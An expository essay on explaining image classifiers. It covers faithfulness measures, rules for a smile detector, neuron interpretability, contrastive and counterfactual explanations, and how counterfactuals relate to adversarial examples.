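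### What the detector does and how it does it

Fong and Vedaldi treat the detector as a function f from a set of possible images, X, to a set of outputs, Y. An output can be a yes or no, written as +1 or −1, or a probability. Their framework deals mainly with *what* f does, meaning the properties of this mapping, such as whether a photograph keeps its label when rotated. It deals less with *how* f does it, meaning the internal mechanism that gives the mapping those properties.

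Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. For example, one can double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. Testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, and someone who only wants to double a number doesn't need to. Similarly, a "wheel" detector built in 2009 from hand-made feature counts and one built today from a deep network might both respond to metal. The description "it responds to metal" would then be true of both, although their internals have almost nothing in common.

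*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), uses "what" and "how" differently. In it, "what" is the task of predicting the label from the image, and "how" includes the cues that the prediction depends on. "It uses the cheeks" is therefore a "how" answer there, while Fong and Vedaldi could state it as a property of the mapping. Here the words have Fong and Vedaldi's sense.

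The textbook also warns that image-label pairs may not be enough to determine which cue a model uses, as in the four-photograph example. Someone who has the finished detector can learn more by running it on new photographs of their choice.

### Explanations as rules that predict

An explanation, as Fong and Vedaldi define it, is a rule that predicts the response of f to certain inputs. Their simplest example concerns a detector for robins. The rule is that the detector answers yes exactly when the image shows a robin:

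Q₁(x; f) = { x ∈ X_c ⇔ f(x) = +1 }

Here X_c is the set of robin images and the double arrow means "exactly when". For any one image the rule either holds or fails. The measure of faithfulness is the rule's expected prediction error,

L₁ = E[1 − δ(Q₁)]

where δ(Q₁) is 1 if the rule holds for an image and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over images drawn from some distribution p(x), meaning a source that supplies some kinds of image more often than others. If the rule holds for 95% of the images from that source, the error is 0.05. A lower error means a more faithful explanation. How sensible the rule sounds doesn't enter into it.

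The robin rule is easy to interpret, because people know what a robin is, but it is not very informative. It fails on exactly the images that the detector gets wrong, so its error rate is the same as the detector's. If a robin detector is 95% accurate, "it detects robins" is a 95% faithful explanation, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows what the detector's builders trained it to do. A detector's accuracy is therefore the score of one candidate explanation, that it detects what it is named for, and some other rule may score higher.

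A rule can also describe how outputs relate to each other. Fong and Vedaldi's example is the rule that f gives two images x and x′ the same output if one is a rotated version of the other.

Q₂(x, x′; f) = { x ∼ x′ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) }

Suppose the rule is "if two photographs are rotations of each other, the detector gives them the same label." To test it, a person rotates photographs, runs the detector on both versions of each, and counts how often the label changes. The average must cover only pairs that are rotations of each other. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, and two photographs drawn at random are essentially never rotations of each other, so the rule would be true of every detector if averaged over random pairs.

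A low error can also come from a rule that covers almost nothing. Suppose the rule applies only to rotations up to some angle θ. At θ = 0 it compares an image with itself and can't fail. At 2 degrees it will rarely fail, and it is hardly worth knowing. Fong and Vedaldi therefore reward larger angles, since a rule for 45 degrees implies the rules for all smaller ones. Say that tests of a smile detector gave these results, and that each degree covered earns a reward of 0.001:

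| Rotations up to | Label changes in | Error minus reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% of pairs | 0 |
| 5° | 0% | −0.005 |
| 20° | 1% | −0.010 |
| 45° | 3% | −0.015 |
| 90° | 25% | +0.160 |

The 45-degree rule, "tilting the picture by up to 45 degrees almost never changes the label", has the lowest total. It is less accurate than the 5-degree rule but much more useful. Fong and Vedaldi note in a footnote that if turning a picture by 5 degrees never changed its label, then no rotation could, because small turns add up to large ones. So the rule has to be approximate, or the angle has to be measured from the normal upright position.

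The general recipe for finding an explanation has the same shape:

minimise over Q in 𝒬:  λR(Q) + (1/n) Σᵢ L(Q(xᵢ; f), xᵢ, f),  with each xᵢ drawn from p(x)

𝒬 is the pool of candidate rules. The sum is the average error of a rule on n sampled images. R(Q) is a penalty that is higher for less desirable rules, usually more complicated ones, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For the rotation rules, R was −θ, so rules with greater coverage had a lower penalty. Complicated rules are penalised partly because they are harder to understand and partly because a rule with many special cases may fit the n sampled images but fail on the next one. Training a detector involves much the same calculation, but here the labels come from the detector instead of people, and the fitted rule describes the detector.

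### Two rules for one smile detector

Suppose a tester runs a smile detector on 1,000 photographs and tests two rules for predicting its labels. Rule A is that the detector returns "smiling" when people see a smile, and rule B is that it returns "smiling" when the cheeks are raised. Volunteers have marked every photograph for both properties, so the tester can apply both rules to each one. A prediction is correct if it matches the detector's label, whether or not the person was really smiling.

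| Photographs | Number | Rule A correct | Rule B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules give the same prediction | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| The rules give different predictions | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 920 (92%) |

Rule A works like the robin rule, so the detector's accuracy is also 88%. A company could honestly advertise the detector as "88% accurate at detecting smiles" even if "detects raised cheeks" described it better.

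All the evidence for choosing between the rules comes from 100 photographs. On the other 900 the two rules succeed and fail together. There are only two labels, so when the rules differ exactly one of them is correct, and the gap between their scores is

gap = d × (2b − 1)

where d is the share of photographs on which they differ and b is the share of those that go to rule B. Here that is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or four percentage points. If the rules were really equally good, a split of 70 to 30 or better for rule B would turn up by luck about once in 25,000 tests.

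Now suppose the photographs came from a collection in which mouths and cheeks nearly always go together, so that the rules differ on only 10 photographs out of 1,000. If the detector behaves as before, rule A scores 93.8% and rule B 94.2%. Both scores are higher than before, but the gap has almost vanished. Rule B matches the detector on 7 of the 10 photographs and rule A on 3, and a split at least that large in rule B's favor would happen by chance about one time in six if the rules were equally good. Looking for photographs of people squinting into the sun, where the rules differ, is a more efficient way to learn which rule is better than running ten thousand more photographs from the same collection. The scores on such a hand-picked set, 30% against 70%, show only which rule is better. The tester still needs an ordinary sample to find out how often either rule holds in normal use.

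There may be a better rule than either A or B. Suppose that 40 of the 100 photographs show a smile without raised cheeks, and the detector labels 25 of them "smiling". The other 60 show raised cheeks without a smile, and it labels 55 of those "smiling". Rule A is then still correct on 30 of the 100 and rule B on 70. But a third rule, "a smile or raised cheeks", is correct on 80 of them and on 93% of all the photographs. If the penalty R is the number of attributes that a rule mentions, the third rule has 0.01 less error than rule B but a penalty term larger by λ, so it is the better explanation when λ is below 0.01. A rule that listed the detector's label for each of the 1,000 photographs would have no error on them, but it could not predict the label of any other photograph.

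Both rules fail on the remaining 50 photographs, so these are the natural place to look for a further attribute, perhaps visible teeth. The recipe can only choose among the rules in the pool, though, so testing won't identify teeth unless someone thinks to include them. If a tester tries hundreds of candidates, however, one of them will fit these particular photographs by luck, so the best rule needs to be checked on new photographs.

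Even a well-run comparison can be unreliable if the rule's terms are unclear. Fong and Vedaldi call the robin rule interpretable because the set of robin images is interpretable, but "raised cheeks" may be less clear. Wu and colleagues' two annotators shared no standard for high cheekbones. If each marked the photographs for a rule about that attribute, the same rule could get two quite different scores for the same detector. The tester would need instructions that people can apply consistently before the error figure meant much.

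The other weakness is that a rule can predict the label without including what the detector depends on. If people who raise their cheeks also narrow their eyes, rule B will look faithful even for a detector that depends only on the eyes. Attributes that occur together in the test set cause this problem, just as they do in the training set. Rules about pairs of images do better. For example, "If two photographs differ only in the cheeks, the label differs" is false for a detector that uses only the eyes. But testing that rule requires pairs of photographs that differ only in the cheeks, and those are hard to make.

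### What a finite test leaves open

A small image made up of 154,587 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, can take so many forms that their count has more than 372,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, which makes this less of a problem than it sounds. Still, no one can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so every black-box result is an inference from a sample.

If two detectors agree on a random sample of photographs, we can estimate how often they might disagree on other photographs from the same source. Suppose they give the same label to all of 1,000 photographs drawn at random. If they differed on more than 0.3% of photographs from that source, the chance of 1,000 agreements would be less than 5%. The two detectors are therefore nearly interchangeable on typical photographs from that source. But a kind of photograph that turns up once in 10,000 draws has a 90%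 chance of being absent from the sample, and the detectors may always differ on that kind.

For photographs from a different source there is no bound, and D'Amour and colleagues' networks show that such differences do occur.

The same goes for a single detector and its explanation. Rule B might score 92% for faithfulness on celebrity photographs and far less on passport photographs, in which hardly anyone smiles. The definition of faithfulness contains p(x), so the score always depends on the source of images, and neither figure is the rule's true faithfulness. Naming that source whenever reporting the score would be a good habit.

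Fong and Vedaldi choose to study the detector under normal operating conditions to exclude artifacts, which are odd inputs that produce nonsensical outputs and that a network would almost never receive in ordinary use. This is clearly the right choice for a camera that takes a picture when someone smiles. It is less clearly right for a system that somebody has a motive to fool, such as a filter that blocks certain pictures, because the attacker picks the images and can quickly make a very rare input common.

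Explaining why one particular photograph got its label requires a narrower source of images. Fong and Vedaldi define a local explanation as a rule that predicts f only in the neighbourhood of one image, x₀, so the sample consists of altered copies of that photograph. A local rule might be "blurring the mouth changes the label, and blurring the hat does not". Such a rule can be very faithful near x₀ and still be of little use for the next photograph, where the cheeks may matter more.

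An outsider may not be able to run a method even if it is labeled "black box". Fong and Vedaldi's method, which searches for a small region whose removal lowers the score, uses the gradient of f, the rate at which the score changes with each input number. An engineer with the network can get the gradient from one extra pass through it. A customer who sees only scores would have to change the numbers slightly, one at a time, which for a small picture takes 154,588 queries, including one for the original. Other methods need only scores.

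### How readable the internals are

One argument for testing a detector from outside is that its internals mean nothing to people, but that premise has been challenged. A neuron is a single entry in one of the lists of numbers that a layer produces. In a paper on small language models, the AI company Anthropic (2023) stated the common view at the time that the neuron, though the obvious unit to examine, is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

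In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence, and that the neuron responds to V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The reasoning about rules A and B for a whole detector applies here to a single neuron. "Cats and cars" and "pointed shapes" both fit cat faces and car fronts, but they give different predictions for a pool table. The lack of response to the dobermann's face counts against a third candidate, "animal faces".

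Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image model, with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas earlier work had found almost none. Cammarata's essay also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output, counted separately) have one main job.

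Studies of language models from 2026 point the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as descriptions in terms of the learned features built to replace them, meaning that they involve as few active parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The paper also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is still only a small part of an answer.

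*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of the three here because of how it checks its descriptions. Tigges and colleagues gave a second model a written description of a neuron and had it predict whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test applies Fong and Vedaldi's measure of faithfulness to a single neuron. It has the same weakness as the 1,000 photographs, because even a vague description can separate the passages a neuron responds to from random ones. Only a comparison with similar passages that don't activate the neuron would show whether the description is exact.

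Sceptics accept much of the evidence but doubt the conclusion. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 to 90% now does not compare like with like. Hindustan Times gives Cammarata's new estimate for the older model, GPT-2 XL, as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large rise, though part of it may come from a change in what counts as interpretable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata concedes that the exact percentage depends on the threshold used, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

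Nanda also objects that we may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, and this is the important objection for a smile detector. A label comes from many neurons in combination. If an engineer finds one neuron for curved mouths and another for raised cheeks, whether the detector needs both or either depends on how later layers combine them. The quickest way to find out may be to run the detector on a photograph with a curved mouth but no raised cheeks, and on another with raised cheeks but no curved mouth.

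Readable neurons in one retrained classifier also don't make every image detector readable. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the layers that extract features from images as still at an early stage and concentrated on the top few layers, where meaningful units are more likely. The premise that a detector's internals are unreadable is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, but it remains a fair working assumption for most image detectors in use. Customers who receive only scores can't inspect the internals, whether or not they are readable.

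### When the internals are needed

Some questions about a detector do need its internals, such as which candidate rules to test. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of the patterns of activity inside an image classifier, drawn from hundreds of thousands of examples. A special version of the map showed how the network distinguished frying pans from woks. Many of the differences were predictable, such as squarer pans and deeper woks, but noodles also counted in favour of "wok". The researchers then tested this without using the internals, by adding noodles to the corner of a picture, which fooled the network 45% of the time. A tester with no access to the internals could have run the same experiment, but would have had to think of trying noodles without the map's help.

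Sampling will almost certainly miss a rare trigger. For example, a detector might behave normally on every photograph except those with a particular small sticker in one corner, either by accident or because someone with access to the training data arranged it. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Whether this works for image detectors would need to be tested, but the reason for looking inside is the same, because the parameters can be examined even if the trigger never appears.

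A guarantee that covers every possible input also has to be based on how the function is built, because testing a sample of inputs can't provide one. Engineers can sometimes prove such guarantees for conventional software, but for large networks they have mostly had to accept much weaker ones.

Only some repairs to a detector require access to its internals. An engineer who learns from a "wheel" detector's outputs that it responds to metal can add wooden carriages to the training set without inspecting its weights. Farhadi and colleagues' method of selecting features, however, needed access to the features. Both kinds of repair are checked from the outside, by testing the detector on new images of wheels with no metal near them.

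One objection is that an account that leaves the hidden layers uninterpreted doesn't explain the label, however well it predicts it. A user can predict from Rule B which faces the detector will get wrong, but can't learn from it what happens between the pixels and the score. A user who asks "why" may or may not be asking about those intermediate steps.

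## What the question "why this label?" asks for

Suppose a detector labels a photograph "smiling" and someone asks why. A friend who looks at the picture might answer that the corners of the mouth turn up. An engineer who has tested the detector might answer that its score depends mostly on the cheeks, and that this person's cheeks are high. Both answers can be true, but the friend has given a reason to believe the picture shows a smile, while the engineer has given the cause of the detector's output.

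Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls an account of why a decision is good a justification, and notes that it need not describe how the decision was made. The difference is clearest when the label is wrong. If the detector labels a person squinting into the sun "smiling", the label has a cause but no justification. When the label is correct, a justification is easy to mistake for a description of the cause. Anyone could write "because the mouth curves upwards" after looking at the photograph, without running the detector, yet it sounds like a finding about the detector.

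Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A person asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and it answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. An entomologist could give the same answer from a textbook, so the answer states a cause only if the program's output depends on the number of legs. The person's next question, why eight legs and not six, is about this dependence, and the program answers by highlighting the legs it counted. When the person asks how it links eight legs to spiders, it answers that almost every animal with eight legs in its training pictures was labelled "spider". A question about causes can therefore be about the features of the picture, how the program measures them or how it was trained. For an attribute detector, the question is usually about the features.

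### What people expect of an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. The main finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of something else, often something they had expected. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "She was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

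Even a smile detector, which has only two labels, leaves the foil unclear, because "not smiling" covers a neutral face, a frown and a picture of a teapot. "There is a face in the picture" may well explain why a photograph was labelled "smiling" when the teapot was not, but it doesn't explain why an almost identical face was labelled "not smiling". The foil can also be the same photograph at another time, as when a company updates its detector and the label changes.

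A "why" question is easier to answer when it names an alternative. Miller reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that having six legs is enough to explain why an animal counts as a beetle rather than a spider, although six legs alone don't make anything a beetle. The answer can leave out eyes and wings because it only has to cite a difference between the two cases. Lipton called this requirement the Difference Condition, and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes it up for AI. Lipton also showed that answering "why P rather than not-P?" in general requires the full list of causes. Someone who asks about a two-label detector may therefore need to name a narrower alternative, such as a second photograph.

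Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller also discusses, think that people sometimes just want to know how something came about. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben thinks that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well enough. The dispute matters little for detectors because, even if some people want a full causal account, most who ask about a label expected a different one or want to know what would have changed it.

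People also expect an explanation to be selective. An engineer could print a complete and correct list of every multiplication that led to a score. Miller would call this causal attribution, which is only part of explaining, because nobody has picked out the one or two causes that matter to the person asking. People also fit explanations to the listener, so an answer that suits the engineer may mean nothing to the person in the photograph. Statistics alone seldom satisfy people. "Faces that score this high are smiling 92% of the time" is a reason to trust the label, but it doesn't tell them what caused it.

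A convincing but false explanation is worse than none for somebody who needs to know when a smile detector fails, because it encourages trust in labels that are wrong. Miller's suggestion that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a likelier one is therefore a poor guide here, since it applies when the aim is to win a person's trust.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Citing a cause can mean two things. Evidence in an image is necessary for a label if removing it changes the label. It is sufficient if it is enough by itself to produce the label, whatever the rest of the image looks like. The four simple rules for smiles that fitted the same training photographs come apart on this point. Take a photograph with a curved mouth and raised cheeks, which all four rules label "smiling":

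| Rule | Curved mouth necessary | Curved mouth sufficient | Raised cheeks necessary | Raised cheeks sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mouth" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Cheeks" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Both" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Either" | no | yes | no | yes |

The "either" rule is the most likely to mislead a tester. Straightening the mouth alone leaves the label unchanged, and so does lowering the cheeks alone. The tester may conclude that neither matters, although the rule depends on nothing else. Only changing both at once would reveal that the label depends on them.

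*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses a stricter definition of "necessary". A part of an input is necessary for the decision if every input that differs from the original in exactly that part gets a different decision. The paper's example is a program that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

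On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program picks the mountain. The mild weather is necessary for this choice, because any other temperature leads to the beach or the cinema. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program picks the cinema, and neither the weather nor the hobby is necessary. If only one of them changed, the program would still pick the cinema on a mild day or with a friend who likes climbing, but not on a hot day or with a friend who likes skiing. Changing both doesn't always change the choice either, since a mild day with a skier also leads to the cinema.

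For the reader, it is still true that "if it had been hot, the program would have picked the beach". Amgoud and Cooper call this a sufficient reason too, but they mean a change that is enough to alter the decision, not evidence that is enough to produce it. They show that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals return the least demanding kind, one change that alters this one decision while everything else stays the same. People can easily read too much into such a counterfactual. "With a straight mouth, the label would have been different" does not imply that other photographs need a curved mouth to get the label "smiling", or that every other shape of mouth would lose it.

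### The closest input with a different label

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answers of this kind for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can check the figure, dispute it or try to earn more without knowing how the program works.

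A counterfactual explanation has the general form that the program gave output p because certain variables had certain values, and would have given output p′ if those variables had had other values, with everything else unchanged. Wachter and colleagues adapted this from philosophical work on knowledge and belief. Suppose a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" explains her trust but gives nobody else a reason to share it. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation of a label describes what the label depends on but leaves open whether the label is right.

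To find a counterfactual for an input x, a computer looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output that the person wants to see, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term is large while the output is still wrong, and the second is large if the input has changed a lot. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search holds the function's parameters fixed and adjusts the example.

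The answer then depends on what counts as close. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to be different about a student for the network to predict an average grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. For the same student and network, it returned 2.9 and 34.1 when they rescaled the distance to allow for how much each variable differs between students.

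The search also changed race. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, and the first results included meaningless values such as −0.3. Once the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the closest counterfactual for the black students they list always changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the output. Likewise, "with a straight mouth, the label would have been different" doesn't show that a smile detector ignores the cheeks.

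A counterfactual describes how the program would respond to a changed input, but making that change in the world can change other things too. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of an applicant who spends years reaching the salary in the explanation and is then refused by the bank for being too old. With faces, a person could hardly pose for "a straight mouth and everything else the same", because the cheeks drop when the smile goes.

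### A counterfactual that tells a person nothing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The standard way to make one is to look for the closest input with a different label, which is the same search used to find a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

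For example, suppose a colour photograph of a smiling person has 200 by 200 pixels, which gives 120,000 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A simple detector multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph scores 1.0 above the threshold for "smiling".

1. To lower the score, decrease every input that has a positive weight and increase every input that has a negative one.
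2. If each input moves by δ, the score falls by 120,000 × 0.01 × δ = 1,200δ.
3. The score has to fall by 1.0, so δ = 1/1,200, or about 0.0008.
4. One grey level, the smallest step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Each input therefore moves by about a fifth of a grey level.

Changing the inputs by an imperceptible fraction more switches the label to "not smiling". All the weights are the same size, so spreading the change evenly gives the smallest squared distance, and the resulting image is the closest counterfactual. Its straight-line distance from the original is 0.29, whereas two photographs that differ by 0.25 per input on average are at least 87 apart.

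The change works because all 120,000 tiny changes to the inputs move the score in the same direction. If each input changed by the same amount in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.003. An ordinary image file can't store a fifth of a grey level, but changing 25,500 of the inputs by one whole level each has the same effect and would also be invisible.

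Written as an explanation, the result has the form that Wachter and colleagues asked for. The detector returned "smiling" because the first input was 0.4180, the second 0.3312 and so on. If the first had been 0.4172, the second 0.3320 and so on, it would have returned "not smiling". This is all true, but a person who reads all 120,000 pairs of numbers will know no more about why the photograph got its label.

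Real detectors are more complex than this, but their labels can be just as easy to change. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 3.7% when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to three grey levels.

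### Browne and Swift's argument

If a single search produces both the helpful answer about the loan and the useless one about the photograph, something else must make the difference. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this the explanatory divide. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are formally the same computation.
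2. Counterfactual explanations explain a decision to a person, and adversarial examples do not.
3. Two proposed accounts of this difference fail. One blames the distance measure, and the other holds that adversarial images are not "possible worlds".
4. So the difference lies in whether the changed variables mean something to the listener.

One calculation gave both a counterfactual and an adversarial example for the simple detector above, so it is hard to dispute that the two are computed the same way.

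The claim that only one of them explains has exceptions on both sides. A grade average of 8.4 is a poor explanation even though everyone knows what a grade average is. And an engineer does learn from an adversarial example that invisible changes can flip the detector's labels. But the lesson is much the same whichever photograph the example starts from, so it doesn't explain why this face got the label "smiling" and the next face did not. The claim therefore holds for that question.

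Wachter and colleagues had objected to how work on adversarial examples measures distance, because it favours small changes to many variables, while people understand changes to a few. Browne and Swift reply with an experiment in which Su and colleagues changed a single pixel. In most cases this made a network give at least one wrong label. Although the change was sparse and visible, it did not explain why the network gave the label.

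The simple detector supports Browne and Swift, who think that information about meaning is missing. Suppose that closeness means the sum of the absolute changes, which Wachter and colleagues recommend in a weighted form because it tends to favour changes to few variables. Moving 100 well-chosen inputs the whole way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 gives the same total as moving all 120,000 by about 0.0008. The 100 altered inputs would appear as scattered dots of the wrong colour, and the explanation would be that the photograph lacked these dots. So no such measure on pixel values is enough. A measure that treated two pictures as close when people see little difference in meaning between them might do much better, but it would already contain the missing information.

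The objection about possible worlds is that adversarial images lie slightly outside the set of real images, so nothing in the world would ever produce them. Browne and Swift answer that manipulated images are everywhere, and that adversarial pictures have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with cheap cameras. So such images can occur, though they may still be very rare unless someone makes them on purpose.

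Realism may be part of what makes an example explain a label, but it isn't enough. For example, a face might look the same to everyone in two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart, while the detector labels one "smiling" and the other "not smiling". Both frames are real photographs and they are extremely close, but showing the pair to a viewer explains nothing. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) requires both realistic examples and changes that a human observer can see and interpret. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals would need further research before anyone could rely on them for images.

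An argument by elimination also needs a complete list of candidates, and Browne and Swift eliminate only two. Later writers have proposed others.

### Misclassified, close or tiny

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must by definition be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier of handwritten digits that always returned the true label would still have counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, the closest picture with a different label might be a real 9. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it would never mislabel a picture.

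Adversarial examples and counterfactuals also differ in how close they must be to the original input. An attacker only needs an input close enough to pass unnoticed, and one slightly further away may even work better on other classifiers. Freiesleben requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible, because otherwise it may contain changes that made no difference. Suppose a woman would have got a loan with a higher salary, and gender has no effect on the program's decision. She would also have got the loan if she had been a man with a higher salary, but that alternative is a little further from her actual case and would lead her to think that her gender counted against her.

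Both points are right about the definitions, but neither accounts for the explanatory divide. By Freiesleben's definitions, the altered photograph in the calculation above is a counterfactual, because it is the closest input with a different label. The person in it is still smiling, so it is also misclassified, which makes it an adversarial example.

A counterfactual can also explain a decision when the altered input is misclassified. Another of Freiesleben's loan applicants tricks the program by claiming two more pets than she has. Nothing relevant about her has changed, so the altered form is an adversarial example. "With two more pets on the form, you would have got the loan" is still a good explanation of her rejection, and it exposes a flaw in the bank's program.

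*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by the size of the change rather than by misclassification. It counts an altered input as adversarial if no single feature has changed by more than a small amount. This correctly classes the altered photograph as adversarial, but it works less well for loans. If an applicant missed the income limit by £1, the counterfactual is a tiny change that fully explains the refusal.

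In all the useful cases, the person can say what changed. Freiesleben in effect agrees, because the definition of a counterfactual explanation, unlike that of a bare counterfactual, requires that a human can understand its presentation. Browne and Swift's conclusion therefore holds up well, with one correction.

They hold that explaining a deep network requires finding meaning in its hidden layers, unless its inputs are already meaningful. Their invented example is an image labelled "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87 the label would have been "car". Freiesleben objects that researchers have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without using concepts from the model's hidden layers. In one case, changes to a handwritten digit suggest that a classifier tells a six from a five largely by the line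 at the lower left. The computer changed pixels, which mean little individually, but a person comparing the two pictures sees a missing stroke. So the listener must be able to describe the difference between the two inputs, such as a mouth that was curved and is now straight, but the variables that the computer changes need not have meanings. Producing pictures with such differences is a separate and harder problem.

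### Patterns that people do not see

So far the invisible change to the photograph has looked like an accident of arithmetic. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often use patterns that really do go with the label. In their framework a feature is any function φ that turns an image x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change δ:

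useful: average of y · φ(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, meaning that it helps classify ordinary photographs but invisible changes to them can reverse its relation to the label. The weighted sum in the simple detector would be a non-robust feature if it tended to be higher for smiles, but by less than an attacker could take away with such changes.

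To test whether real collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture very slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole collection.
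4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. So the alterations must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

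But the explanation doesn't cover all adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and showed them pictures that fooled the original. If an alteration uses a pattern from the data, the copies should have learned that pattern too, and their outputs should change. If their outputs barely change, the alteration exploits a flaw specific to the original network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

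| Largest change to any value | Share of successful attacks that barely moved the copies |
|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 64% |
| 3 grey levels | 40% |
| 5 grey levels | 15% |
| 8 grey levels | 0.2% |

"Barely" here means less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures from the two classes. When new networks were trained on mislabelled sets built from alterations designed not to affect the copies, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. So for the smallest changes, much of what the search finds is specific to one network.

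Suppose a smile detector depends on a faint pattern that accompanies real smiles. The answer "because the picture contains this pattern" would be true of the detector and even contrastive, since other photographs lack the pattern. It would still fail as an explanation because the listener can't recognise the pattern, describe it or tell whether the next photograph has it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that as long as models rely on such features, people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model.

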